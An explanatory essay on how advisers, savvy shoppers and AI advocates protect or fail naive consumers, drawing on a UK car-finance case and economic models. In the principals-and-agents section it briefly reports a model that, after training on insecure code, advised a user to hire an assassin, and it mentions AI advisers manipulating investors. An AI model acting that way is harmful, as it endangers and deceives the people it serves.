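# Advisers, savvy buyers and AI advocates as protectors of naive parties in an AI economy

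## Naive parties, their protectors and the claim under test

People often buy things they cannot judge, such as loans, insurance, car repairs or medical care. Many rely on someone who can judge better, like a broker, a rating agency, a consumer group or a friend who shops carefully. Economists and lawyers have long studied when that help works and when the helper makes things worse. Companies now also sell AI agents, programs that can search, compare, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf. Some consumer advocates and researchers hope these agents could give everyone the protection that only some people get today. A more ambitious hope is that the agents could protect people from other AI systems far more capable than the people themselves.

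### A car loan with a hidden commission

Marcus Johnson bought a second-hand car with a loan that the dealer arranged. The UK Supreme Court decided his case together with two similar ones in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). All the claimants had relatively low incomes and little financial knowledge. According to the court, the dealer in each case presented a single finance offer, which they accepted.

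Mr Johnson did not know how much commission the lender, FirstRand, was paying the dealer. It was a quarter of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total interest and fees on the loan. FirstRand also had a right of first refusal on the dealer's finance business, but the paperwork gave the impression that the dealer was choosing among "a select panel of lenders" to suit the customer. Mr Johnson did not read it. The judges doubted that a lender could expect a commercially unsophisticated customer to study such documents, especially as the relevant lines were not prominent. They found his relationship with the lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act and awarded him the commission with interest.

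Mr Johnson was a naive party in this deal, meaning someone who cannot foresee how a deal will harm them because they lack information or misread the other side's incentives. A savvy party knows the available deals or understands the other side's incentives, and chooses accordingly. These terms describe a person's position in one deal, not their intelligence, so a surgeon can be naive about car finance.

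Many other borrowers were in his position. In its plan for a compensation scheme, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2026), counted 12.1 million car finance agreements from 2007 to 2024 as eligible, with an average payment of £829. Many of these loans carried a discretionary commission, which let the dealer earn more from the lender by adjusting the customer's interest rate. Customers who thought the dealer was helping them were relying on someone who could earn more by making their loan worse. For loans from April 2014, the FCA estimated that the average loss equalled what the customer would have saved with a 17% lower annual rate, such as about 8.3% instead of 10%. Most of the compensation has not yet been paid. Three lenders and the group Consumer Voice have challenged the scheme. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it in July and is due to hear the case in February and March 2027,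 according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026).

Many sellers profit from customers who know less than they do, and much of that profit is harmless. Exploitation means gaining from a party's mistakes about a deal, beyond what that party would accept if they understood it. A borrower who knew about the commission and signed anyway, because the car was worth it and the bank was far away, would not have been exploited in this sense.

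### Two ways of being savvy

Mr Johnson could have escaped in either of two ways, which call for different skills. The economist Mark Armstrong distinguishes them in a survey of markets where only some customers are savvy (Armstrong (2015), *Search and Ripoff Externalities*). The first is to be well informed about prices, quality or one's own taste for the product. Armstrong's examples are a shopper who can tell from the label whether she will like a wine, and one who knows the range of television prices because she is online. Mr Johnson would have needed to know what other lenders charged a borrower like him.

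The other is to be strategically savvy, which means understanding the game that the sellers are playing. Such a buyer may know no prices and be unable to judge quality, but she understands how quality relates to price in that market and buys accordingly, or she foresees that a seller will have a reason to raise the price later. She also predicts her own behaviour, for instance that she will forget to cancel a free trial. A strategically savvy borrower in Mr Johnson's position would have reasoned that dealers do not arrange loans for nothing, and would have asked what this dealer was earning or gone to a bank for a second quote.

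Strategic naivety does more harm than a lack of information. An uninformed but strategically savvy buyer can always stay out of a market that looks bad, so on average she does not lose by taking part. Armstrong notes that a strategically naive buyer, by contrast, can end up worse off than if she had bought nothing. Strategic naivety can also keep a buyer uninformed. Someone who believes that all lenders charge about the same has no reason to compare them, so even a free comparison website will not help her.

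The same gap matters when people choose their protectors. A buyer who knows she is uninformed will look for advice and want to know who pays the adviser, but one who misreads incentives may misread the adviser's too.

In several of the models that Armstrong surveys, charges on naive customers fund the low prices that savvy customers enjoy. This is the opposite of what one might naturally assume, which is that the savvy help the naive at their own expense.

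### Principals, agents and advocates

Economists call a person who acts for someone else an agent, and the person they act for the principal. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an agent as someone you pay to assist you. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often take something extra, called an agency rent, at the principal's expense.

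An intermediary is a third party between buyer and seller who advises, rates, certifies or negotiates. Some intermediaries are not agents of the person they seem to be helping. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the two. They ask separately whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it determines what the two sides can do.

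Mr Johnson's dealer was a go-between, and it was acting for the lender when it presented the loan. The Court of Appeal had sided with the customers on grounds that required the dealers to be fiduciaries, meaning that they owed their customers single-minded loyalty. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a dealer who offers to find a suitable loan does not thereby promise to set its own profit aside, and that no reasonable onlooker would think so. Since two courts differed on whether the dealers owed this loyalty, a customer like Mr Johnson was unlikely to work it out at the sales desk.

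Kapoor and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can plan and act towards goals in complex environments with limited human input. Operator, an early agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. An AI advocate is an AI agent that searches, reads, negotiates or complains on behalf of one person or group. A platform agent, by contrast, is run by a company that also profits from the user's choices. The two may look the same from the outside. *Building Consumer Agency*, an essay from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you".

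A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot specify everything the system should and should not do, just as no employment contract covers every situation, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is trying to achieve. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes, and the model then recommended that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Economists' terms can at least describe such cases. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

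An AI can exploit someone without being misaligned. For example, a lender's AI might talk a borrower into a bad loan because the lender wants it to. A misaligned AI might exploit the lender as well.

### The argument

The case for AI advocates as protectors runs as follows.

1. In human markets, third parties protect naive people.
2. They can do so when they are competent, loyal, independent of the exploiter, and have access to the deal.
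3. AI advocates could meet these four conditions cheaply for everyone.
4. So AI advocates could protect people from more capable AI.

Competence, one of the four conditions, is the ability to tell a good deal from a bad one and to see what the other side stands to gain. Loyalty means acting in the client's interest rather than that of whoever built, owns or pays the adviser. The dealer who helped Mr Johnson with his car loan knew the loan market well, and so was competent, but was not loyal to him.

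To be independent, a protector must not be under the exploiter's influence, work in concert with it, or share its faults. A broker who is loyal to a client but takes every figure from the lender's brochure is not independent, and will miss whatever the lender leaves out.

Access means that the protector can see the terms that matter and step in in time to change them. Reading the paperwork does not always reveal those terms. The documents did not disclose FirstRand's tie to the dealer, so a careful friend who read every page would have been misled, just as Mr Johnson would have been. The regulator and the courts uncovered such arrangements, but years after the customers had signed.

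The word "cheaply" matters too, because human protection often costs too much when the sum at stake is small. ABC Money's *FCA sets rules for car finance settlement offers* (2026), citing the regulator, reports that car finance customers who claim compensation through a law firm or claims company may pay up to 36% of it in fees. That is nearly £300 on the average payment of £829, though anyone can complain to the lender for free. The customers who pay these fees may well be the ones who were naive about the loan.

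Software could change these costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically cut transaction costs, which are the time and money people spend finding, negotiating and completing a deal. Researchers at MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, think consumers will adopt such agents first where human intermediaries already work, as in property, job search, insurance and finance. Consumer Reports imagines a "personal consumer advocate" for everybody, which could also compare cases across many customers and organise those customers to act together.

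Every step of this argument has critics. Few people deny that third parties sometimes protect the naive, but Armstrong points out that savvy customers who gain from charges on the naive have a reason to lobby against rules limiting those charges. The client also has to recognise a protector who meets the four conditions, but someone who could reliably tell good advice from bad would have less need of an adviser.

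The premise that AI advocates could meet the conditions draws the most objections, and there is at least one for each condition:

- On competence, Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents got far better deals than others, so a person with a weak advocate might simply lose to a seller with a strong one.
- On loyalty, Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's.
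- On independence, Hadfield and Koh note that the mistakes of AI shoppers may not cancel out, since many agents could lean towards the same marketplaces.
- On access, Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to build systems that work best with their own agents, which would leave an outside advocate at a disadvantage.

Even people who accept the premises disagree about whether all this would hold against more capable AI. Hanson sees no support in the economics of agency for the fear that smarter agents serve their principals worse, and he doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off choosing more capable advisers. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears a future in which advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money has done some good. Most of the economic models also assume that the principal knows what an agent could do,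 which may not be true when a person faces a far more capable AI.

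## When savvy buyers protect others, and when others pay for them

Most people who book a hotel room or buy a phone contract have no adviser. They may still get a decent deal if the seller also has to please savvy customers. Economists call this a search externality, in which everyone gets better deals when a market has more savvy buyers. In a ripoff externality, by contrast, charges on naive buyers fund better deals for everyone, including the savvy. Armstrong models both, and small changes in the assumptions can turn one into the other.

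### Shoppers who lower everyone's price

The classic model of a search externality comes from the economist Hal Varian. In a simple version, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make and is worth 1 to every buyer. A share s of buyers are savvy and choose the lower of the two prices. The others pick a seller at random and pay whatever it charges, up to 1. They may lack time to compare prices or wrongly believe that all sellers charge the same.

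Both sellers charge 1 if no buyers are savvy, and undercut each other until the price reaches zero if all are. With a mixture of buyers, no fixed price can last. If both sellers charged 1, either could cut its price slightly and win all the savvy buyers. But once prices fall far enough, a seller earns more by giving up on the savvy buyers and charging 1 to its half of the naive ones. So each seller varies its price unpredictably, much as shops hold sales at irregular times.

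Charging 1 to half of the naive buyers earns a seller (1 − s)/2. Any other price p that it sometimes charges has to earn the same amount, since otherwise the seller would stop using it. At price p the seller still gets its half of the naive buyers, and it also gets the savvy ones if its rival happens to charge more. Therefore

p × [(1 − s)/2 + s × (chance that the rival charges more than p)] = (1 − s)/2.

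Solving this for the chance gives the full spread of prices, which runs from (1 − s)/(1 + s) up to 1. A naive buyer faces one random price from that spread and on average pays

((1 − s)/2s) × ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

The two sellers together always earn 1 − s, so subtracting what the naive buyers pay leaves what the savvy ones pay.

| Share of savvy buyers | Lowest price charged | Average price, naive buyer | Average price, savvy buyer |
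|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When half the customers in a market are savvy, a naive buyer pays slightly more than half of what she would pay if every customer were naive. As savvy buyers become more common, the gap between the prices that naive and savvy buyers pay first widens, then narrows. Brown and Goolsbee, whom Armstrong cites, observed a similar rise and fall in the spread of life insurance prices as more people used comparison websites.

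Adding sellers does not help naive buyers. When half the buyers are savvy, going from two sellers to four lowers the price savvy buyers pay from 0.45 to about 0.35 but raises the price naive buyers pay from 0.55 to about 0.65. Each seller is less likely to be the cheapest, so it has more reason to focus on customers who don't compare prices.

The spillover to naive buyers persists even when commission-paid salesmen steer them to the most expensive seller, but it disappears when sellers collude. If the sellers are patient enough to keep to an agreed price of 1, everyone pays 1, however many savvy buyers there are. More savvy buyers make cheating on the agreement more tempting, but they also make the price war that would follow more costly, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

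Sellers can also reduce the number of savvy buyers by making prices hard to compare. Armstrong describes a variant in which each of two sellers chooses between two ways of presenting its price. When both use the same format, every buyer can compare prices and buys from the cheaper seller. When the formats differ, some buyers are confused and pick at random. The sellers therefore vary their formats as well as their prices, and they make a profit that a common format would eliminate. An AI agent that could convert any tariff into a single total would have the same effect as a common format, at least for its own client.

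### A price cap that leaves everyone paying more

Shopping around takes effort, so people do it only if savvy buyers pay enough less than naive ones. Suppose that finding out both prices costs 0.05. More buyers then start shopping around until the gap between the average naive and savvy prices shrinks to 0.05, which happens when about 95% of buyers are savvy. At that point savvy buyers pay about 0.05 plus the 0.05 search cost, and naive buyers pay about 0.10 on average, so both groups spend about the same. A few unlucky naive buyers still pay close to 1, about ten times that amount.

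Armstrong imagines a regulator who responds to these cases by capping the price at 1/4. For any given share of savvy buyers, average prices fall to a quarter of what they were, and so does the gap between them. The gap, which was at most about 0.10, is now at most about 0.026, so nobody will spend 0.05 on looking, and both sellers charge the maximum. Everyone now pays 0.25 instead of 0.10, and the sellers earn five times as much.

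Something like this may have happened with American credit cards. Knittel and Stango found that for much of the period from 1979 to 1989, states with a ceiling on interest rates had higher average rates than states without one. They proposed that the ceiling gave lenders an obvious rate to coordinate on. Armstrong suggests an alternative explanation, that the ceiling left borrowers with no reason to search.

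The same reasoning shows why cheap AI search could help people who never use it. If an AI agent cut the cost of looking from 0.05 to 0.01, about 99.5% of buyers in the model would become savvy and the rest would pay about 0.015. However, if nobody looks, both sellers charge 1, and a single buyer who does look finds no lower price. This can continue however cheap the agent becomes, as long as using it costs something.

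### How few people read the terms

American legal scholars and some courts have relied on the search externality to argue against regulating small print. Their informed-minority argument is that enough customers read the terms to stop sellers from imposing bad ones on everybody. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured the size of this minority by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

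The argument needs far more readers than that. Schwartz and Wilde, who gave the argument its best-known form, offer an example in which competition works well when a third of buyers know the prices on offer. In Varian's model, two savvy buyers in 1,000 would lower the average price naive buyers pay from 1 to 0.998.

The first version of the licence study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), also estimated what it would cost a seller to promise maintenance and support, one term that favours customers. The seller would do better to lose every customer who reads the licence than to offer this term, and this would probably remain true with at least ten times as many readers. Some sellers may still offer fair terms to protect their reputation, but the study did not test this.

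Making the licence easier to find does not seem to solve the problem. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that a more prominent licence attracted few extra readers. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding the licence, since comparing products online takes so little effort. An AI advocate could do this work for almost nothing, and if a third of shoppers had one, the informed minority might finally exist. But sellers respond to lost sales, so the advocates would improve the terms only if they or their clients refused to buy when the terms were bad.

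### The hotel room and the hidden charge

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, describe a market in which naive customers subsidize savvy ones. In their example, a hotel room costs 100 to supply, and guests can also run up 20 in charges for extras such as parking, telephone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. The hotel advertises the room price but not the extras. Naive guests choose a hotel by its room price and then pay the 20. Savvy guests expect the charges and avoid them, for example by bringing a mobile phone or taking taxis instead of renting a car they would have to park.

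Competition drives the hotels to break even. If every guest is naive, each one brings in 20 on top of the room price, so the room sells for 80. If half are naive, the average guest brings in 10 extra, so the room sells for 90. Naive guests then pay 110 in total, while savvy guests pay 90. In general, the room price is 100 minus 20 times the share of naive guests.

| Share of naive guests | Room price | Naive guest pays | Savvy guest pays | The hidden charge lasts if avoiding it costs less than |
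|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 100 | – | 20 |
| 50% | 90 | 110 | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | 98 | 118 | 98 | 2 |
| 1% | 99.80 | 119.80 | 99.80 | 0.20 |

The figures for savvy guests don't include the effort of avoiding the hidden charge. When every guest is naive, the charge does little harm because it lowers the price of the room. A guest who becomes savvy still gets the lower price but no longer pays the charge that funds it. Naive guests get the worst deal when only a few of them are left.

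An honest competitor may gain nothing by trying to stop this. Suppose that half of all guests are naive and that a new chain, which Gabaix and Laibson call Transparent, offers rooms for 100 with free extras and advertises that other hotels charge 20 for theirs. A guest who learns this can pay 100 at Transparent, or pay 90 at her old hotel and avoid the extras there. If avoiding them costs her less than 10, she stays at her old hotel. Transparent has taught her how to save money but has not won her business. The old hotel has no reason to teach her either, because it would lose the 20. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it holds even when advertising is free.

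The charge stays hidden only if the share of naive guests is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge. If the charge is 20, avoiding it must cost less than 10 when half of the guests are naive, and less than 2 when a tenth are. If avoiding it costs 5 and a tenth of the guests are naive, hotels do better by disclosing the charge. They sell the room for 95 and advertise the extras at 5, so everyone pays 100.

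British banking had a similar cross-subsidy. Armstrong reports that in 2006 about three-quarters of account holders paid no fees for unauthorised overdrafts, while 1.4 million customers paid more than £500 each. These fees made up about 30% of the banks' revenue from current accounts and helped fund free banking for customers who stayed in credit.

Capping the hidden charge helps the people who pay it, unlike the price cap in Varian's model. Suppose that a tenth of guests are naive, the others can avoid the charge without effort, and a regulator cuts it from 20 to 5. The room price rises from 98 to 99.50. Naive guests then pay 104.50 in total instead of 118, while each savvy guest pays 1.50 more. Savvy guests therefore have a reason to lobby against the cap, and they outnumber naive guests by nine to one.

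Naive customers do not always subsidise savvy ones when they overlook a charge. In another of Armstrong's models, all customers want the extra and must buy it from the company that sold them the main product. Savvy customers therefore consider the extra's price when they choose a company, so companies have to compete on it. Hotel guests who avoid the parking fee put no such pressure on that fee. In Armstrong's worked example, the extra costs (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is again the share of savvy customers. The price is 0.50 when nobody is savvy, 0.33 when half of customers are, and 0.09 when nine-tenths are. Naive customers pay the same price as savvy ones, so they benefit too.

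### When only some people have an AI advocate

AI advocates will probably reach some people long before others. How they affect people without one depends partly on what they do for their clients. An advocate that compares the full cost of two phone contracts, including charges most people overlook, gives the phone companies a reason to lower those charges for everyone. But if an advocate signs its client up for free trials and cancels each one a day before the first payment, the people who forget to cancel pay for those trials.

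If the share of people with an advocate rises from half to nine-tenths, the average price for a person without one falls from 0.55 to 0.16 in Varian's model. In the hotel model, her bill rises from 110 to 118.

Advocates could even keep a charge hidden that hotels would otherwise advertise. If only 1% of guests lack an advocate, Gabaix and Laibson's condition for a charge to stay hidden requires that avoiding it costs less than 0.20. Finding a taxi or a nearby restaurant usually takes effort worth more than that, so with human savvy guests the hotels would advertise their charges openly. Software that declines the extras automatically might cost less than 0.20 to use, and then the charge could stay hidden. It would bring in very little money, though, and a hotel might drop it just to avoid complaints. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade as customers learn about it,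 but they also expect companies to keep inventing new ones.

### When sellers can tell who has help

Naive buyers benefit in Varian's model only because sellers cannot tell them apart from savvy buyers. Armstrong considers a market where savvy buyers use a price-comparison website, naive buyers walk into a shop, and each seller can set different prices online and in the shop. Competition drives the website price down to cost, while the shop price rises to the monopoly price. If nine out of ten buyers are savvy, the average price naive buyers pay would rise from 0.16 to 1.

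Sellers may find an AI agent easier to recognise than a careful human shopper, especially if agents come to them through a separate channel. They might not even need to recognise it, because a company can offer one cheap tariff among many expensive ones and leave savvy buyers to find it.

In the hotel market, people without an advocate would be better off if hotels could recognise them. Hotels would compete for guests who were about to spend 20 on extras by offering them rooms for 80. These guests would pay 100 in total instead of 118, and savvy guests would lose their subsidy and also pay 100.

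This works only if all the hotels have the information. A company often learns from its own records which of its customers overlook fees, while its competitors do not know. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2015) shows how the company can then keep profiting from those customers. A credit card company, for example, can charge its savvy customers more up front than its naive ones, so that the savvy ones are the first to leave for a better offer. A competitor that tries to win the profitable naive customers with a low fee will also attract the unprofitable savvy ones, which limits how low a fee it can offer. Johnen's remedy is to give all companies the customer data, so they can compete for naive customers directly and bring prices down to cost. However, a list of people who overlook fees would also be valuable to fraudsters.

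Sellers can also use data to estimate what each customer is willing to pay. *Pigou Meets Wolinsky* (Groh and von Wangenheim, 2024) finds that such personalised pricing can help naive buyers, although one would expect it to hurt them most. In the model, two firms sell different versions of a product. A buyer has to visit a firm to learn how much she likes its version and what it costs. Only the first visit is free. With personalised pricing, the firm also learns how much she likes its version and sets her price accordingly.

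A buyer who understands this never visits the second firm, because she expects it to charge her exactly what its product is worth to her. The first firm knows she will not leave, so it also charges her all that its product is worth to her. She therefore gains nothing from the market, however small the cost of a second visit.

A naive buyer thinks prices are unrelated to her tastes. She sees that prices vary and hopes to find a product she loves at a low price, so she is more willing to visit the second firm than she would be if each firm charged everyone the same. This makes the firms compete harder. Unless visits are prohibitively expensive, naive buyers are better off with personalised prices than without them.

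When a market contains both savvy and naive buyers, making more people aware of personalised pricing leaves everyone worse off, because aware buyers shop around less. A right to shop anonymously helps everyone, as long as some people use it. Only savvy buyers would use it, so the customers firms can still identify are more likely to be naive buyers who shop around.

An AI advocate could therefore do harm if it only warned people about personalised prices. It would do better to shop anonymously or routinely ask every seller for a price. In Groh and von Wangenheim's model, savvy buyers gain from personalised pricing if they visit both firms at no cost.

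### What AI search leaves for later buyers

Some AI tools may make searching easier without helping their users judge quality. *Deception and Competition in Search Markets* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2018) shows how this can drive good products out of a market. In its model, some firms sell good products and others sell inferior ones with hidden flaws. Savvy buyers look for a good product that suits them, while naive buyers cannot judge quality and look only for an attractive price.

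As searching becomes nearly effortless, competition for savvy buyers reduces honest firms' profit margins to almost nothing. Deceptive firms still profit from naive buyers, so almost all firms end up selling inferior products. Savvy buyers still gain, since they can quickly sort through the bad products to find a good one, but naive buyers may lose. In this model, unlike in the hotel example, the presence of naive buyers also harms savvy buyers, who waste time examining products they will never buy.

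People without an advocate also depend on earlier customers' ratings and reviews. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) models how AI search affects this information. In its example, a series of customers each want to hire a caterer. They can check some things before booking, such as whether the caterer is free on the day, but each check takes time or money. They learn other things, such as how the food tastes, only at the event. Each customer sees the results of earlier checks and bookings. If a good caterer has a run of bad luck early on, later customers may stop considering it, and then nobody finds out that it is good.

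When prices are fixed, cheaper checks help later customers in the long run, because more good caterers stay under consideration and each customer spends less on searching.

More thorough checks can harm later customers, depending on what the booking platform records. Suppose AI agents start asking about dietary requirements before booking, whereas customers used to discover the problem at dinner. In the case Lucier and colleagues analyse, where a single payment covers all the checks, later customers are at least as well off in the long run if the platform records which check each caterer failed. If it records only that the caterer failed, later customers cannot tell a caterer who could not cater for one guest's allergy from one who is never available. Because of the extra check, caterers fail more often and each failure is less informative, so customers may give up on good caterers.

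Lucier and colleagues ran simulations with 15 firms, five possible checks and 5,000 customers. When customers could make all five checks in advance, an average of 13.3 firms were still under consideration at the end if the platform recorded the result of every check, but only 6.7 if it recorded just the overall result. The estimated benefit per customer was 0.92 with the full record and 0.76 with only the overall result. In the main simulation, more thorough checks still raised this benefit with either kind of record, so recording only the overall result reduced those gains without reversing them.

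Detailed records are not enough to protect customers once firms can change their prices. More thorough checks leave each customer with fewer caterers that meet all her needs, and those few can charge more. Lucier and colleagues show that customers can end up worse off in this way even if customers as a group never give up on a good caterer.

All customers in this model have the same search tool. Lucier and colleagues expect real adoption to be uneven, and point out that what the first users learn may be less relevant to people who differ from them. For example, a caterer's record with customers who use AI agents could be a poor guide for someone who books by telephone. The model also assumes that all feedback is truthful and that every agent acts faithfully for the person it serves.

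## What makes a paid protector reliable: advisers, rating agencies and consumer groups

Human advisers do not always act faithfully for their clients, partly because of who pays them. Many mortgage brokers and pension advisers, like Mr Johnson's car dealer, are paid by commission and charge the client nothing. Many clients misunderstand this arrangement. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) cites a survey of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought financial products. More than half thought that advisers, or even a company's own sales staff, gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid a fee for the advice.

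### How a commission bends advice

Inderst and Ottaviani model an adviser who helps a client choose between a basic product and a premium one, such as a plain mortgage and a more complicated one. The basic product suits most people, and competition keeps its price at cost. A single company sells the premium product. The adviser looks into the client's circumstances and estimates the chance, q, that the premium product is the right one. She earns a commission t if the client buys it. If the client ends up with the wrong product, she loses k, which could be a fine, lost business or a bad conscience.

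Recommending the premium product earns her t, but she loses k if it turns out to be wrong, which has a chance of 1 − q. Recommending the basic product costs her k with a chance of q. So she recommends the premium product whenever

q > 1/2 − t/(2k).

Without a commission, an adviser recommends a product when it is more likely than not to suit the client. If k is £1,000, a commission of £400 lowers the required probability from 50% to 30%.

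An invented example shows how much this can cost. Suppose the right product is worth £1,200 more to a client than the wrong one, neither product costs anything to supply, and the premium product suits one client in three. Suppose also that the probability that the adviser's estimate exceeds q is (1 − q)². An unbiased adviser then recommends the premium product to a quarter of her clients.

Inderst and Ottaviani call clients "wary" if they understand the adviser's incentives. A wary client is strategically savvy, though she knows little about the products and cannot see the commission. She can see the price, and she knows that a company with a large profit on each sale has a reason to pay for more sales. She therefore takes a high price as a sign that the advice is biased, and will pay less for that advice. The company and the adviser do best if the company sells the premium product at cost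 and pays no commission, while the adviser charges the client a flat fee and the company takes its share of that fee from the adviser. In the example the fee is £100, which is what unbiased advice is worth to the average client.

A naive client believes that the advice is unbiased whatever the price. She expects a one-in-four chance that the adviser will recommend the premium product, so a £400 price with free advice looks no worse to her than a £100 fee. But the £400 price comes with a £400 commission, which lowers the adviser's threshold for recommending the product to 30%, and 49% of clients are now advised to buy it. Clients pay £196 on average instead of the £100 they expected, and they are less likely to get the right product.

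| | Fee for advice | Price of premium product | Clients advised to buy it | Clients who get the right product | Average result compared with taking the basic product unadvised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary clients | £100 | £0 | 25% | 75% | £0 |
| Naive clients, k = £1,000 | £0 | £400 | 49% | 70% | −£157 |
| Naive clients, k = £400 | £0 | £400 | 100% | 33% | −£800 |

Wary clients just break even, because the company has no competitor and can charge them the full value of the advice. Naive clients do worse than if they had never met the adviser. When k falls to £400, the adviser recommends the premium product to everybody, so her advice contains no information.

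Wary clients can protect naive ones in this model, much as careful shoppers do through the search externality. A company that has to make everyone the same offer chooses the flat fee and unbiased advice if enough of its clients are wary. If too few are wary, it makes an offer that only naive clients accept. The protection also disappears if the company can make both offers at once, because wary clients then pay the fee while naive clients take the free advice, seeing no reason to avoid it.

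### Bans, disclosure and competition

Banning commissions removes the naive client's loss in this example, and capping them at £200 cuts it from £157 to about £58. Regulators in several countries have moved to restrict commissions. In 2009, Britain's regulator proposed that independent financial advisers should earn their income from client fees.

However, a commission can also give the adviser a reason to investigate what a client needs. Most clients are better off with the basic product, so an adviser without a commission could recommend it to nearly everyone and seldom be wrong. She has the strongest reason to investigate when she would otherwise be undecided, because what she learns will then determine her recommendation. With k at £1,000, a commission of £333 makes her undecided at the start. A higher commission makes her favour the premium product from the start, so she has less reason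 to investigate. Inderst and Ottaviani show that wary clients can be better off with a somewhat biased adviser who investigates than with an unbiased one who doesn't, especially when the product is specialised. Banning commissions would leave these clients with worse advice.

Disclosure avoids this drawback, but it protects naive clients only if it makes them wary. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, which Inderst and Ottaviani cite, disclosing a conflict of interest could also lead advisers to give more biased advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning.

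Wariness protects clients less when the company and the adviser deal at arm's length, so that the adviser cannot hand part of her fee to the company. The company can then profit only through the price of its product, and it pays commissions even when every client is wary and knows that the advice is biased. Disclosure would help the company too in this case, because the company could prove to its clients that it was paying no commission.

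Competition between sellers lowers the prices naive clients pay and also makes the advice they get less biased, because sellers have less money left for commissions. But companies still earn more when clients are naive, so they have little reason to explain how advisers are paid. Schoar, an economist who has studied financial advisers, adds that poorly informed clients can make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because other advisers lure those clients away with exaggerated claims.

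More competition among advisers can make the advice worse. *Metasearch and market concentration* (Foucart, 2020) models intermediaries, such as insurance brokers or travel websites, that search for a good deal on a client's behalf. All of them put effort into searching, but only one makes the sale. The more of them there are, the less each one searches, and a client who takes the first recommendation gets a poorer match. The result reverses if clients can decide whether to compare intermediaries. When there are more intermediaries, comparing them is more worthwhile, so more clients do it and every intermediary has to search harder. More intermediaries therefore protect naive clients only if other clients respond by comparing. Surveys of people who buy investments suggest that most consult only one adviser.

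### What happens when a client asks for advice

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested American advisers by sending them people trained to pose as clients with different portfolios. Some posed as clients who had been moving their money into whichever investments had recently done well, a mistake that generates business for advisers. Others said they held a lot of stock in a single company, or low-cost index funds, which follow the market and earn advisers little.

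A loyal adviser would have corrected the first two portfolios and left the index funds alone. The advisers in the study generally did not correct their clients' mistakes and encouraged them to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, to clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

Bad recommendations are often hard to prove, because two sensible advisers might suggest different investments. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studies a market where the right answer is clearer, life insurance in India. Agents there sell term insurance, which pays out only if the client dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines this cover with savings. Whole life policies earn the agent far more.

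They are also very poor value. One policy from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. A buyer could instead have bought term insurance for 2,767 rupees a year and saved the difference in government certificates paying 8%. He would have had more cover every year, and after 25 years his savings alone would have been worth 50% more than the policy.

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended whole life or a similar policy. The researchers then had the visitors say outright that they wanted insurance cover and preferred to save in a bank. Agents still gave the right advice in only 9% of the next 60 or so visits.

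The main experiment varied the client's needs and beliefs independently. Some visitors asked for affordable cover for their families, so term insurance suited them. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which could justify a whole life policy. Each visitor also mentioned having heard that one of the two products was good, whether or not it suited them.

When term insurance suited the client, 5% of agents recommended it alone and 74% recommended only whole life. One agent claimed that term insurance was not for women, and another asked a client whether he was planning to kill himself. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the client needed it, and 10 points more likely when the client had merely heard that it was good. They mostly added it to a whole life policy, which makes little sense for someone who only wants cover.

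Agents also went along with a client's mistaken preference for term insurance, although correcting it would have earned them a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a client puts the sale at risk. If so, commissions do harm even when they favour the suitable product, because an agent who earns nothing without a sale has a reason to go along with the client's mistake. Working for the state did not help either, as agents for government-owned insurers were 12 percentage points less likely than others to include term insurance.

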